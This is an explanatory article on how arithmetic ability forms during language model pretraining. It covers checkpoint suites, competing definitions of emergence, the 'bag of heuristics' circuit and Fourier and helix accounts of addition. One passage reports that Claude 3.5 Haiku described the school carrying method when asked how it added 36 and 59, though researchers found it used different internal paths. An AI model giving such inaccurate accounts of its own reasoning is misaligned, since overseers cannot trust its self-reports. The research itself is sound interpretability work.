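# How arithmetic ability forms during language model pretraining: gradual or sudden?

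## What does it mean to say that arithmetic emerges gradually?

A capable large language model continues the text "226 - 68 =" with 158, although nobody programmed a procedure for subtraction into it. It develops this ability during pretraining, the long first phase of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. At the start of pretraining, the model's internal numbers are random, and so is its answer. Researchers want to know whether the ability to do arithmetic then builds up over a large part of training or arrives within a short stretch.

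People usually call the appearance of such an ability "emergence", but they use the word for at least three different things. Whether arithmetic emerges gradually or suddenly depends on which one they mean.

### From text to a number

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, each of which may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a number. Many models store every whole number up to some limit as one token. The limit is 1,000 in Meta's Llama3-8B, according to *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of how arithmetic forms during pretraining. Such a model reads "226 - 68 =" as four tokens and has to produce the answer as the single token "158". The method children learn at school, in which they borrow from one column to the next, needs separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues therefore caution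 that analyzing models that split numbers into single digits might lead to different conclusions.

To choose the next token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. It then converts the logits into probabilities, so that a token with logit *z* gets a probability proportional to *e* to the power *z*. Suppose the correct answer, "158", has a logit of 9, "168" has a logit of 8, and every other token has a much lower one. The probabilities of "158" and "168" are then about 73% and 27%, and a model that always outputs its most probable token answers correctly. If the logit for "158" were 7 instead, the percentages would swap and the model would answer "168".

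Training is a long series of steps, in each of which the model processes a batch of text. The training program measures how much probability the model gave to the token that came next at each position, then adjusts the weights, the model's internal numbers, to make those tokens slightly more probable. The loss is an average penalty that grows as the model gives the actual next tokens less probability. The model is trained to predict the answer to a sum in the same way as any other token.

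A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in training. Researchers can load the copy from step 20,000, give it the same sums as the finished model, and examine its parts. The parts that matter most here are attention heads and neurons. Attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another, for example from "226" to the "=" sign, where the model must produce its answer. Neurons, the units of the feed-forward (MLP) layers, activate on some inputs and raise or lower the logits of certain tokens. A circuit is the small set of components that accounts for most of a model's behavior on one task. Nikankin and colleagues found such a circuit for arithmetic. They described its core as a "bag of heuristics", meaning many neurons that each respond to a simple number pattern and slightly raise the correct answer's logit.

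### Models with a saved history

Most developers publish only a model's final weights, so outsiders cannot study how it developed during training. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the model families then in common use and found one checkpoint per model for GPT-2, two for OPT and eight for BLOOM. Pythia's own suite, led by the open research group EleutherAI, has 154 checkpoints per model, and much of the evidence on arithmetic comes from it.

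Pythia includes models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the individual weights). The team trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. Within each version, every model processed the same data in the same order, so a difference between a small and a large model at the same step cannot come from the data. Each step uses 2,097,152 tokens (1,024 sequences of 2,048), and the full run of 143,000 steps uses just under 300 billion. The team saved checkpoints most often at the beginning, where change is fast: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps.

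The Pythia models are weak by current standards. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* notes that the largest one scores around chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 topics. Biderman and colleagues found that the models below 1 billion parameters performed poorly on sums as easy as a number below 100 plus a number up to 50, even late in training and with up to 16 worked examples in the prompt. So in practice, a study of how arithmetic develops in Pythia has to use the larger models.

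The other main open model family is OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2 published more than 500 checkpoints per base model with the first release. For OLMo 2, Ai2's *OLMo* code repository lists checkpoints at least every 1,000 steps, over training runs more than ten times as long as Pythia's. The larger OLMo 2 models use larger batches, so each of their steps covers more text.

| Model | Steps in main stage | Tokens in main stage | Tokens per 1,000 steps |
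|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, all sizes | 143,000 | 0.3 trillion | 2.1 billion |
| OLMo 2 1B | 1,907,359 | 4.0 trillion | 2.1 billion |
| OLMo 2 7B | 928,646 | 3.9 trillion | 4.2 billion |
| OLMo 2 13B | 596,057 | 5.0 trillion | 8.4 billion |

Unlike Pythia, OLMo has an annealing stage after the main stage of training, which uses mostly web text. During annealing, the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, falls, and the data switch to a smaller, selected mixture. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the third generation's mixture, 100 billion tokens that the team chose partly to strengthen mathematics and code. If arithmetic improves sharply at this stage, the new data are an obvious possible cause, so the improvement is poor evidence about how the skill develops on ordinary text.

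Even these suites can have few checkpoints in the part of training that researchers most want to examine. Ai2 later retrained its 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from its original starting weights for the first 37,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000. The new series shares only four checkpoints with the original release, at steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, according to Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*. Because training on large clusters is not fully deterministic, the new checkpoints may perform slightly differently from the originals. The newest suite, Olmicro, which Ai2 presents as Pythia's approach for a newer generation of models, has 1,707 checkpoints across five model sizes from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

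### Three questions under one word

The most widely cited definition of emergence concerns model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Arithmetic was among its leading examples. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the ability to add and subtract three-digit numbers appeared at 13 billion parameters, and the ability to do so with four- and five-digit numbers appeared only at 175 billion. These results show emergence across scale, but they include only each model's score at the end of training, so they don't show how any single model reached that score. Wei and colleagues also stressed that the size at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better training data may bring it to smaller models.

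Emergence over training concerns one model at successive checkpoints. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) define a task's emergence time as the first checkpoint at which accuracy passes a threshold. They applied this definition to 91 simple tasks in several model families, including Pythia and OLMo, and found that copying text emerged first and multistep arithmetic much later. Any ability that passes the threshold gets an emergence time, whether accuracy rose suddenly or gradually. They say they were interested in the order in which tasks emerge rather than how sharply accuracy rises.

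The third question is when the components inside the model that do the arithmetic take on their roles, and whether they do so together or one after another. The best-known claim that arithmetic emerges gradually is about this question. Nikankin and colleagues compared the neurons in one model, Pythia-6.9B, at successive checkpoints and concluded that the mechanism develops steadily rather than abruptly. This conclusion is compatible with a jump in accuracy, and with a jump between small and large models.

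An invented example shows how the three answers can differ. A researcher tests a small and a large model from the same family on the same thousand subtractions, and also counts the neurons in the large model that already help with subtraction.

| Training step | Small model: accuracy | Large model: accuracy | Large model: useful neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0% | 1% | 50 |
| 60,000 | 1% | 3% | 100 |
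| 100,000 | 2% | 76% | 150 |
| 140,000 | 3% | 80% | 200 |

Whether arithmetic emerges gradually depends on what is measured. The finished small model scores 3% and the finished large model 80%, which shows emergence across scale. During the large model's training, performance leaps between steps 60,000 and 100,000, but the mechanism forms gradually, gaining 50 neurons at every checkpoint. All three descriptions are right because each neuron adds only a little to the logit of the correct answer, and the model's output changes only when that logit overtakes the strongest rival.

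If the large model's accuracies were instead 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the leap during training would disappear, but the contrast between the finished models would stay the same. Adding a third model of intermediate size that finished at 40% would make the increase in accuracy with model size look more gradual, without any change in the original two models.

### Gradual compared with what?

Any change takes some amount of training, so "gradual" and "sudden" need a unit of measurement. One approach is to count the steps accuracy takes to rise from 10% to 90% of its final value, and compare that with the distance between checkpoints. Suppose the rise takes 5,000 steps in a Pythia model, which is about 10 billion tokens, or 3.5% of the run. A researcher who uses every available checkpoint will have four or five measurements from during the rise, so it will look gradual. Using only every tenth checkpoint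 leaves at most one such measurement, and the same rise will probably look sudden.

Most studies use far fewer checkpoints than developers have released, because each one has to be loaded and tested. Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 steps, or 21 billion tokens. When they say the mechanism develops gradually, they mean over several of these intervals, so it could still change in bursts within one. They started at step 23,000 because that was the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic performance. By then the model had processed 48 billion tokens, 16% of its training. Their analysis therefore misses the change from no arithmetic to decent arithmetic, which is what most people would have in mind when they ask whether the ability arrived suddenly.

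Wide gaps between checkpoints are common in other studies too. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, it uses none between step 256,000 and step 512,000, a gap of more than a trillion tokens, which is over three times Pythia's entire training. Other researchers space their checkpoints by ratio. The ten OLMo 2 checkpoints in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) run from 1 billion tokens to about 4 trillion, each at roughly two and a half times the token count of the one before, so about 60% of the main stage falls between the last two. This spacing suits early changes, which are fast, but it can make a slow late change look like a jump. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), a study of the language model BERT, similarly warns that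 several improvements may have looked simultaneous only because they fell in a later part of training with fewer checkpoints.

Whether arithmetic appears to emerge gradually depends as much on the score plotted on the vertical axis as on the spacing of the horizontal one. Exact match, which counts an answer only if every token is right, can hide steady progress, and Wei and colleagues themselves suggested that some apparent emergence may come from scores like this. The accuracy threshold for counting a task as learned also matters. For 45 pairs of models, Liu and colleagues compared the order in which the two models learned their tasks, using a rank correlation where 1 means an identical order. The average was 0.81 when the threshold was the same fixed accuracy for all models, but agreement dropped substantially when it was a fraction of each model's own best score. They suspect that weak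 models caused the drop, because a model that never exceeds 5% accuracy can reach most of its best score early without having learned the task in any useful sense.

Averages, by contrast, can make sudden changes look smooth. If a model always outputs its most probable token, its answer to "226 - 68 =" is either right or wrong, so it changes from wrong to right in a single training step. But if a thousand problems make that change at different points over 50,000 steps, accuracy across all of them rises gradually. The overall loss averages over far more, since it covers every kind of text. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that abrupt advances are frequent throughout training and that this averaging conceals them. Their method splits the change in loss into separate components and groups the training examples whose loss changes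 in similar ways. They applied it to a model trained on synthetic arithmetic and another trained on English text, and found groups that corresponded to interpretable breakthroughs in the models' abilities.

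## How does a trained model work out a sum?

Researchers need to know what a finished mechanism looks like before they can follow its development across checkpoints. Nikankin and colleagues studied the finished mechanism mainly in Llama3-8B, then repeated the main experiments on Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They gave none of these models extra arithmetic training. Each prompt contained only a problem such as "226 - 68 =", with both numbers between 0 and 300 and an answer that fits in one token.

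Researchers looked for the mechanism using only problems that each model already answered correctly. This excluded few problems for Llama3-8B, which got 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions right. Pythia-6.9B, the model used for the checkpoint evidence, got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right. It scored 75% on division, but half of the division problems had the answer 0. Any account of how Pythia subtracts therefore covers only the few problems it gets right.

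### Which parts of the model matter?

Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching to find the important components. This method replaces a component's activity with its activity on another input. They first ran the model on one problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and stored the activity of every component. They then ran it on another, such as "226 - 68 =", but swapped in the stored activity of one attention head or MLP layer at one token. If that component matters, the probability of "158" should fall and that of "38", the answer to the first problem, should rise.

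The measure of a component's importance is the average of two ratios: the rise in the probability of "38" divided by its original value, and the fall in the probability of "158" divided by its new value. If "38" went from 0.1% to 0.2% and "158" went from 80% to 20%, the ratios would be 1 and 3, and the component would score 2.

Only a few attention heads scored highly. In Llama3-8B, a head in layer 16 copies the first operand to the "=" position, a head in layer 15 copies the second operand, and a head in layer 2 copies the operator. These three heads take part in all four operations. Addition, subtraction and division each need only six heads in total, but multiplication needs 20.

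The MLP layers do most of the computation. The first one adds information about each number separately. For example, one of its neurons is active for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and another for numbers that end in 8. Attention heads then copy this information to the "=" position, where the MLP layers in the second half of the model use it to compute the answer. Nikankin and colleagues located this step with linear probes, which are simple classifiers they trained to predict the answer from the model's internal activity. The probes reached high accuracy only at the "=" position, from layer 16 of 32 onward.

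To measure how much of the behavior this circuit explains, they set every component outside it to its average activity across all arithmetic problems. They then divided the correct answer's logit by the highest logit, which gives 1 when the model answers correctly. Faithfulness rescales this ratio so that 0 matches the result with every component averaged and 1 matches the full model. If the ratio were 0.50 with every component averaged, 0.98 with only the circuit intact, and 1 for the full model, faithfulness would be (0.98 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.96.

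The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four operations, with multiplication lowest at 0.90. This average is not the share of problems the circuit alone answers correctly, because whenever the ratio of logits is below 1, even at 0.98, some other token has a higher logit than the right answer.

Most neurons in the later MLP layers were unnecessary. Keeping only the 200 most important neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, still gave high faithfulness. Across 16 layers, this is 3,200 neurons per operation. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it, so Nikankin and colleagues treated the four operations as four separate circuits at this level of detail.

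### What does a single neuron do?

The output of an MLP layer is a sum of contributions from its neurons:

output = *h*₁*v*₁ + *h*₂*v*₂ + *h*₃*v*₃ + …

Here *h* is a neuron's activation, which depends on the problem, and *v* is a list of numbers that stays fixed once training ends. Researchers can apply a method called the logit lens to *v* to see which tokens' logits the neuron raises. They can also plot *h* on a grid with one cell for each pair of operands to see which problems activate the neuron. For example, a neuron that is active for results between 150 and 180 appears as a diagonal band.

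From such grids, Nikankin and colleagues identified five types of heuristic.

| Type | The neuron is active when... | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | an operand or the result lies in an interval | the result is between 150 and 180 |
| Modulo | an operand or the result leaves a given remainder | the first operand is even |
| Digit pattern | the digits of an operand or the result fit a template | an operand has 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
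| Identical operands | both operands are equal | in subtraction, the neuron raises "0" |
| Multi-result (division only) | the result is one of a few unrelated numbers | the result is 4, 5 or 7 |

Some of these neurons respond to both operands and directly raise the scores of tokens that fit, such as all the numbers from 150 to 180. Others respond to only one operand. The tokens whose scores they raise often have no obvious connection to the answer, and these neurons seem to supply information to later layers.

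An automated rule then assigned neurons to heuristics. To test whether a neuron implements "the result is between 150 and 180", the rule compares the *k* problems that fit this description with the *k* problems for which the neuron most raises the correct answer. The neuron gets the label if the two lists overlap by at least 60%. For neurons that respond to a single operand, the rule uses activation alone. One neuron can get several labels. For example, a neuron in layer 31 whose ten strongest tokens run from 250 to 259 matched the ranges 240–270 and 250–300 and the pattern "5 in the tens place".

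The rule labelled 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation. This figure depends on the 60% overlap threshold, which Nikankin and colleagues chose by estimating wrong matches by hand because the true labels are unknown. The threshold is also stricter for some heuristics than for others. Half of all results are even, so a neuron with no preference would overlap with "the result is even" by about 50%, and a mild preference would be enough to pass. A 60% overlap with a narrow range of results is much harder to reach by chance.

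*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) later applied the same classification to Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models, using problems written in symbols, words and code. The neurons mostly kept their heuristics across all three forms, though less consistently for division.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared whole circuits in five models, including three from the newer Qwen3 family. The models used similar circuits for sums in numerals and sums in number words, but a different circuit when they only had to write out "2 * 1 + 3" in words without calculating it. The circuits seem to depend more on the calculation than on the symbols in the prompt.

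### Working through 226 − 68

One neuron in layer 24 of Llama3-8B is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. This neuron alone leaves 31 candidate answers to "226 - 68 =". In a simplified example, three other heuristics of the types above might also apply, each adding exactly 1 to the logit of every number that fits it. The real model adds contributions in the same way, but they vary in size and come from many more neurons.

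| Heuristic | 158 | 168 | 148 | 157 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result is between 150 and 180 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Result is even | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Result leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Result has 5 in the tens place | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Only 158 fits all four heuristics, though each one also fits other numbers. They are called a "bag" because the order of their contributions doesn't affect the total. If the tens-place neuron failed to activate, 158 and 168 would tie, and a small contribution from elsewhere would decide the answer.

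The table doesn't show how a neuron can respond to the result before the model has worked it out. For a neuron that responds to a range of results, a simple calculation could be enough. A neuron's input is a weighted sum of the information available to it. If the size of the first operand has a positive weight and the size of the second has an equal negative weight, the neuron performs a crude subtraction, because its input rises and falls with the difference between them.

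Remainders are harder to compute because they don't steadily rise or fall as a number grows. For example, no weighted sum of 226 and 68 can determine whether their difference is even, since differences alternate between even and odd as they increase. The model needs to store the operands in a form that makes remainders easy to combine, and the main alternatives to the bag of heuristics are theories about that form.

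### Switching heuristics off

Labels alone don't show that a neuron's pattern matters for the answer, so Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablation experiments. In one, they set the activation to zero for every neuron with a particular label, such as "the first operand is even". They then tested the model on 100 problems that fit the label and 100 that didn't, all of which it had answered correctly before. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on the problems that fit the label, and by less on the others.

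Accuracy didn't collapse completely, for two reasons. Some neurons don't activate on problems that fit their label, so the model's answers to those problems didn't depend on them. Every problem has other heuristics that still make the correct answer more likely.

The other experiment removed several heuristics at once. For each problem, the researchers used the operands and the correct result to work out which heuristics should apply, then switched off the neurons that best matched those heuristics. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply. This happened in all four models, although the effect was weaker in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J than in the Llama models.

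This is the best evidence that the labels capture something real, since they predict which neurons the model needs for a given problem. But it doesn't show that the neurons work independently. If they were all parts of one coordinated procedure, removing the ones relevant to a problem would do just as much damage.

Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more heuristic neurons associated with them on average, although the researchers had suspected they might have too few. But in total, those neurons promoted the correct answer slightly less than on the problems it got right. The researchers concluded that the model usually fails because its heuristics promote the right answer too weakly.

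This finding is tentative because the difference is small and comes from only 100 problems. The comparison also covers only the correct answer's logit, but a mistake depends equally on how much the same neurons raise the logit of a wrong answer.

### Numbers as waves

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, had already proposed a way models might handle remainders. They trained GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, further on addition problems such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. The model then answered 99.7% of new problems correctly.

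The logit lens shows the answer that the model would give if it stopped after each layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one, so the model seemed to estimate first and refine later. For 15 + 93 = 108, the MLP in layer 33 gave more weight to all the even numbers, and the MLP in layer 45 separated numbers by their last digit. Most MLP layers also gave more weight to numbers near 108.

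These patterns are easy to describe as waves. The logits of all the number tokens can be plotted as a curve over the numbers from 0 to 520. The Fourier transform splits this curve into waves that repeat at different intervals, or periods. A wave with period 2 can peak at every even number. A wave with period 10 can peak at 8, 18, 28 and so on, while one with period 520 forms a single broad hill.

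In GPT-2-XL, the strongest of the short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The long waves had a broad peak near 108, and the short waves favored 108 over its neighbors. For this problem, the five largest waves were enough to produce the right answer.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model relies on these waves by filtering them out of the attention layers, the MLP layers or both. The table gives the model's accuracy after each intervention.

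| Waves removed | Attention layers | MLP layers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long waves (rough size) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short waves (remainders) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The model's mistakes also fit the theory. Without long waves in the MLP layers, answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit. Without short waves in the attention layers, answers were off by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer and the attention layers mainly work out its remainders.

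Nikankin and colleagues object that this model had extra training on addition, and that waves are only one part of a more complex mechanism. But Zhou and colleagues also found similar waves in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, which they gave only four worked examples and no extra training. Of GPT-J's wrong answers, 93% were off by a multiple of 10, so the last digit was usually right.

However, a wave does not show that a model can use the corresponding remainder. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) proved in *Convergent Evolution* that number representations can contain a strong wave with period 10 even when no linear probe can read the last digit from them. The filtering results are therefore more convincing than the waves themselves.

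### Numbers on a clock face

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a procedure for adding with these waves. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. With these smaller numbers, and an instruction added to the prompt, Pythia-6.9B got 77% of the sums right.

They found that GPT-J represents a number by its position along a line and, at the same time, by its position on several circles. Moving steadily along a line while going around a circle traces a spiral, or helix. Their formula for the representation of a number *a* has one term for the line and two for each of four circles, with periods *T* of 2, 5, 10 and 100:

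helix(*a*) = *C* × [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*) for each *T*]

The matrix *C* maps these nine values into the model's much larger internal space. Kantamneni and Tegmark included the period of 100 partly because it was strong in the data and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

To find out whether the model uses the helix, they used activation patching again. They ran GPT-J on a problem with a different first operand, then replaced that operand's representation. Inserting the model's own representation of *a* increased the logit of the correct answer by 8.34 at the most effective layer. The fitted helix, which has nine terms, increased it by 7.21, and a polynomial of the same size increased it by 3.09. The helix also worked well for subtracting 23, but less well for multiplying by 1.5 or dividing by 5, where a standard statistical summary of the same size did better.

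On this representation, a model could add numbers by adding angles, much as people add hours on a clock. To add 36 and 59, for example, it could start with a dial of 10 positions, which are 36 degrees apart. The 6 in 36 is at 216 degrees and the 9 in 59 is at 324 degrees. Together they make 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180 degrees, which is position 5, the last digit of the sum. On a dial with 100 positions, 36 and 59 are at 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, and their total of 342 degrees is position 95. Turning the dial backward would give subtraction. Earlier research on small models trained only on remainder arithmetic named this the "Clock" algorithm.

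In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the process in four steps:

1. The model represents *a* and *b* as helices at their own tokens.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for *a* + *b*.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits for the answer.

The neurons fit this description reasonably well. GPT-J could still complete 80% of the problems when all but 1% of its neurons were set to their averages. Kantamneni and Tegmark modeled the input to each of the remaining neurons as a combination of waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. When they replaced the real inputs with the modeled ones, they kept about 75% of the performance.

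They don't fully explain step 3, the addition. They suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, which would let it find the combined angle from the two separate ones, but they couldn't isolate this calculation. The helix for *a* + *b* also had less effect on the answer in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. They suggest that the Clock could be one of several methods working together.

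### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the same sum in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Individual neurons often respond to many unrelated things, so the team trained a substitute for the MLP layers whose units, called features, are easier to interpret. They then traced how the features influence one another.

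For 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found two paths that run in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer, as features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other finds the last digit, as a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" leads to "the sum ends in 5". The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. They compare the last-digit features to a lookup table because the model has in effect memorized the sums of single digits.

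The same lookup feature is active well beyond written sums. In one case, the model was predicting the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the right answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995, which again adds a number ending in 9 and a number ending in 6. When the team replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

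The model's explanation of how it had added 36 and 59 was wrong. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, but the researchers found the same two paths as before. They attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learns to add and separately learns to imitate human explanations.

These findings come from the substitute, which reproduces the original model imperfectly, so the experiments on the original, like the one with the citation, are stronger evidence. Lindsey and colleagues also say their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

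### Do these accounts conflict?

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research into an "algorithmic" camp, which includes the Clock, and a "heuristic" camp. For addition, much of the disagreement between them disappears when both descriptions are applied to the same neuron. Suppose a neuron's input is a wave with period 5 that peaks when the sum divided by 5 leaves remainder 3. Kantamneni and Tegmark would say the neuron responds to one circle of the helix for *a* + *b*. Under the rule from Nikankin and colleagues, its label would be "the result leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5". Similarly, a wave with period 10 would get a last-digit label, and part of a very long wave would look like a range.

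*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) comes closest to showing this directly. It identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, 0.2% of the layer, that are important for addition and fall into groups by the period of their waves. Accuracy stayed high when all the other neurons in the layer were turned off, but dropped significantly when only these 28 were. Reversing the sign of their activity also damaged accuracy, as expected if they represent waves that swing between positive and negative values. Many of these neurons also help the model count forward through months and weekdays, but the ones with a period of 100 matter only for addition.

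*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) takes a similar view, arguing that models process units, tens and hundreds in separate circuits, and that heuristic neurons may be the visible parts of those circuits rather than an alternative to them. The researchers based this last point on digit-by-digit plots of a small set of neurons' activity, and they call the evidence preliminary. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, also treats the wave and helix findings as consistent with each other.

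Zhou and colleagues give the attention layers a large role in working out remainders, whereas in the other studies attention mostly copies the operands. This may be partly because filtering short waves out of an attention layer also damages the operands it is copying. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that five of the 20 most important heads in GPT-J write the finished sum directly to the logits in late layers, so attention may both copy operands and help work out remainders.

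The bag of heuristics also contains neurons that the helix can't easily account for. In subtraction, a neuron in layer 29 of Llama3-8B responds to results divisible by 8, and the tokens it promotes most strongly include 192, 384 and 288. The helix's periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100, none of which separates multiples of 8 from other even numbers. Nikankin and colleagues also studied all four operations, while the Clock is a theory of addition. None of these studies offers an equally detailed alternative to the bag of heuristics for multiplication and division.

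### What would make it an algorithm?

Nikankin and colleagues place the bag of heuristics between memorizing answers and following an algorithm. They contrast the model's mistakes with the reliability of a genuine algorithm, but mistakes can't settle the question, because a correct procedure can give wrong answers if its parts are imprecise. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute an algorithm to GPT-J even though it gets about one in five sums of numbers below 100 wrong. They suggest that models use circles because this makes addition less sensitive to imprecision than adding sizes along a line.

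A model that has memorized some sums may still be using an algorithm. Children memorize the sums of single digits, but the method they learn in school is an algorithm because it uses the same small table in every column and carries from one column to the next, however long the numbers are. Claude 3.5 Haiku has this table and uses it in a wide range of contexts, but its two paths for 36 + 59 include no carrying. The model gets the tens digit from its estimate of the sum's size, which works only if the estimate is within 5 of the true sum. That is fairly easy for two-digit numbers, but for six-digit numbers the estimate would have to be accurate to within a few parts in a million, unless other features supplied the digits in between.

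The case for an algorithm is strongest where the model builds an intermediate result and then uses it. GPT-J does this with the helix for *a* + *b*, which its later layers depend on to produce the answer. Nobody has found the step that creates this helix. If a single calculation, such as the trigonometric identity, rotates the helix in the same way for every pair of numbers, "algorithm" is a fair description. But hundreds of neurons might instead each supply a small piece of the helix for some of the pairs, in which case the model would have a bag of heuristics whose combined output happens to form a helix.

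If a model works out sums with a collection of separate neurons, it can improve one neuron at a time during training, with each new neuron making a few more answers slightly more likely. If it uses a single shared calculation, that calculation may be of little use until most of it is in place.

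## What happens to the heuristics between early and late checkpoints?

Nikankin and colleagues traced the bag of heuristics through the training of Pythia-6.9B, which they chose because its checkpoints are public. They asked whether the model uses heuristics for arithmetic from the start or begins with a different method that the heuristics later replace. For example, it might first memorize individual sums and only later develop neurons that respond to ranges and remainders.

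"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" compared 13 checkpoints, from step 23,000 to the finished model at step 143,000. At each one, it measured how many of the finished model's heuristic neurons were already present and how much of the circuit's performance those neurons explained. It also measured how much switching off the heuristics relevant to a problem lowered accuracy.

### How many of the final neurons are already in place?

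A neuron keeps its position in the network throughout training, so researchers can examine the same neuron at any checkpoint. For each neuron that had a heuristic label in the finished model, Nikankin and colleagues checked whether their rule gave it the same label earlier. For example, a neuron that ends up with the label "the result is even" counts as present at step 63,000 only if it already had that label. It doesn't count if only a different neuron responded to even results then. The researchers averaged the share of neurons that counted across all heuristic types and all four operations.

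This share rises during training, so the researchers conclude that the model develops its final mechanism gradually, starting from an early checkpoint. If the mechanism had formed in a late reorganization, the share would have stayed low for most of training and then jumped.

However, the share has to reach 100% at step 143,000, where the researchers compare the final set of neurons with itself, so it can rise even if the number of heuristic neurons stays the same. For example, it would rise in a hypothetical model that always has 1,000 heuristic neurons, but in which a random tenth of them lose their roles in every interval and the same number of other neurons take on new ones. It would also rise in a model where no neuron ever loses its role and the total grows.

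| Training step | Replacement model: heuristic neurons | Growth model: heuristic neurons | Share of final neurons in place, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 | 1,000 | 282 | 28% |
| 63,000 | 1,000 | 430 | 43% |
| 103,000 | 1,000 | 656 | 66% |
| 143,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |

The two models produce the same curve, although heuristic neurons accumulate only in the growth model. The curve therefore shows only that the set of heuristic neurons converges on its final form. To find out whether the set also grows, researchers would need to count the heuristic neurons at each checkpoint, or compare each checkpoint with the next one instead of the final one.

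*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports both the size of a circuit and its overlap between checkpoints for a grammatical task in Pythia. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the set of most influential neurons shrank from 555 at the first of six checkpoints to 83 at the next and 31 at the last. Of those 83 neurons, 70 were among the original 555. This circuit formed largely by shedding neurons, which a comparison with the final 31 alone would not have shown.

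The measure can also make a mechanism look less stable than it is. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed several circuits through the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. One of them completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Individual components of this circuit changed during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. In arithmetic, one neuron could similarly stop responding to results between 150 and 180 and another take over. The overlap with the final set would then be low at early checkpoints even though the model already had the heuristic.

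The curve also can't show whether an individual neuron takes on its role slowly or quickly. A neuron gets a label when its overlap with a pattern reaches 60%, so a slow rise from 55% to 65% and a sudden jump from 0% to 65% both appear as a switch from unlabelled to labelled at a single checkpoint. The curve is smooth because it averages over thousands of neurons that cross the threshold at different times.

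### How much of the work do these neurons do?

Every checkpoint before the last also had heuristic neurons that later lost their roles. To find out how much these mattered, Nikankin and colleagues measured the circuit's faithfulness twice at each checkpoint, once with all of its heuristic neurons and once with only those it shared with the finished model. Faithfulness with only the shared neurons was, on average, 79% of faithfulness with all of them.

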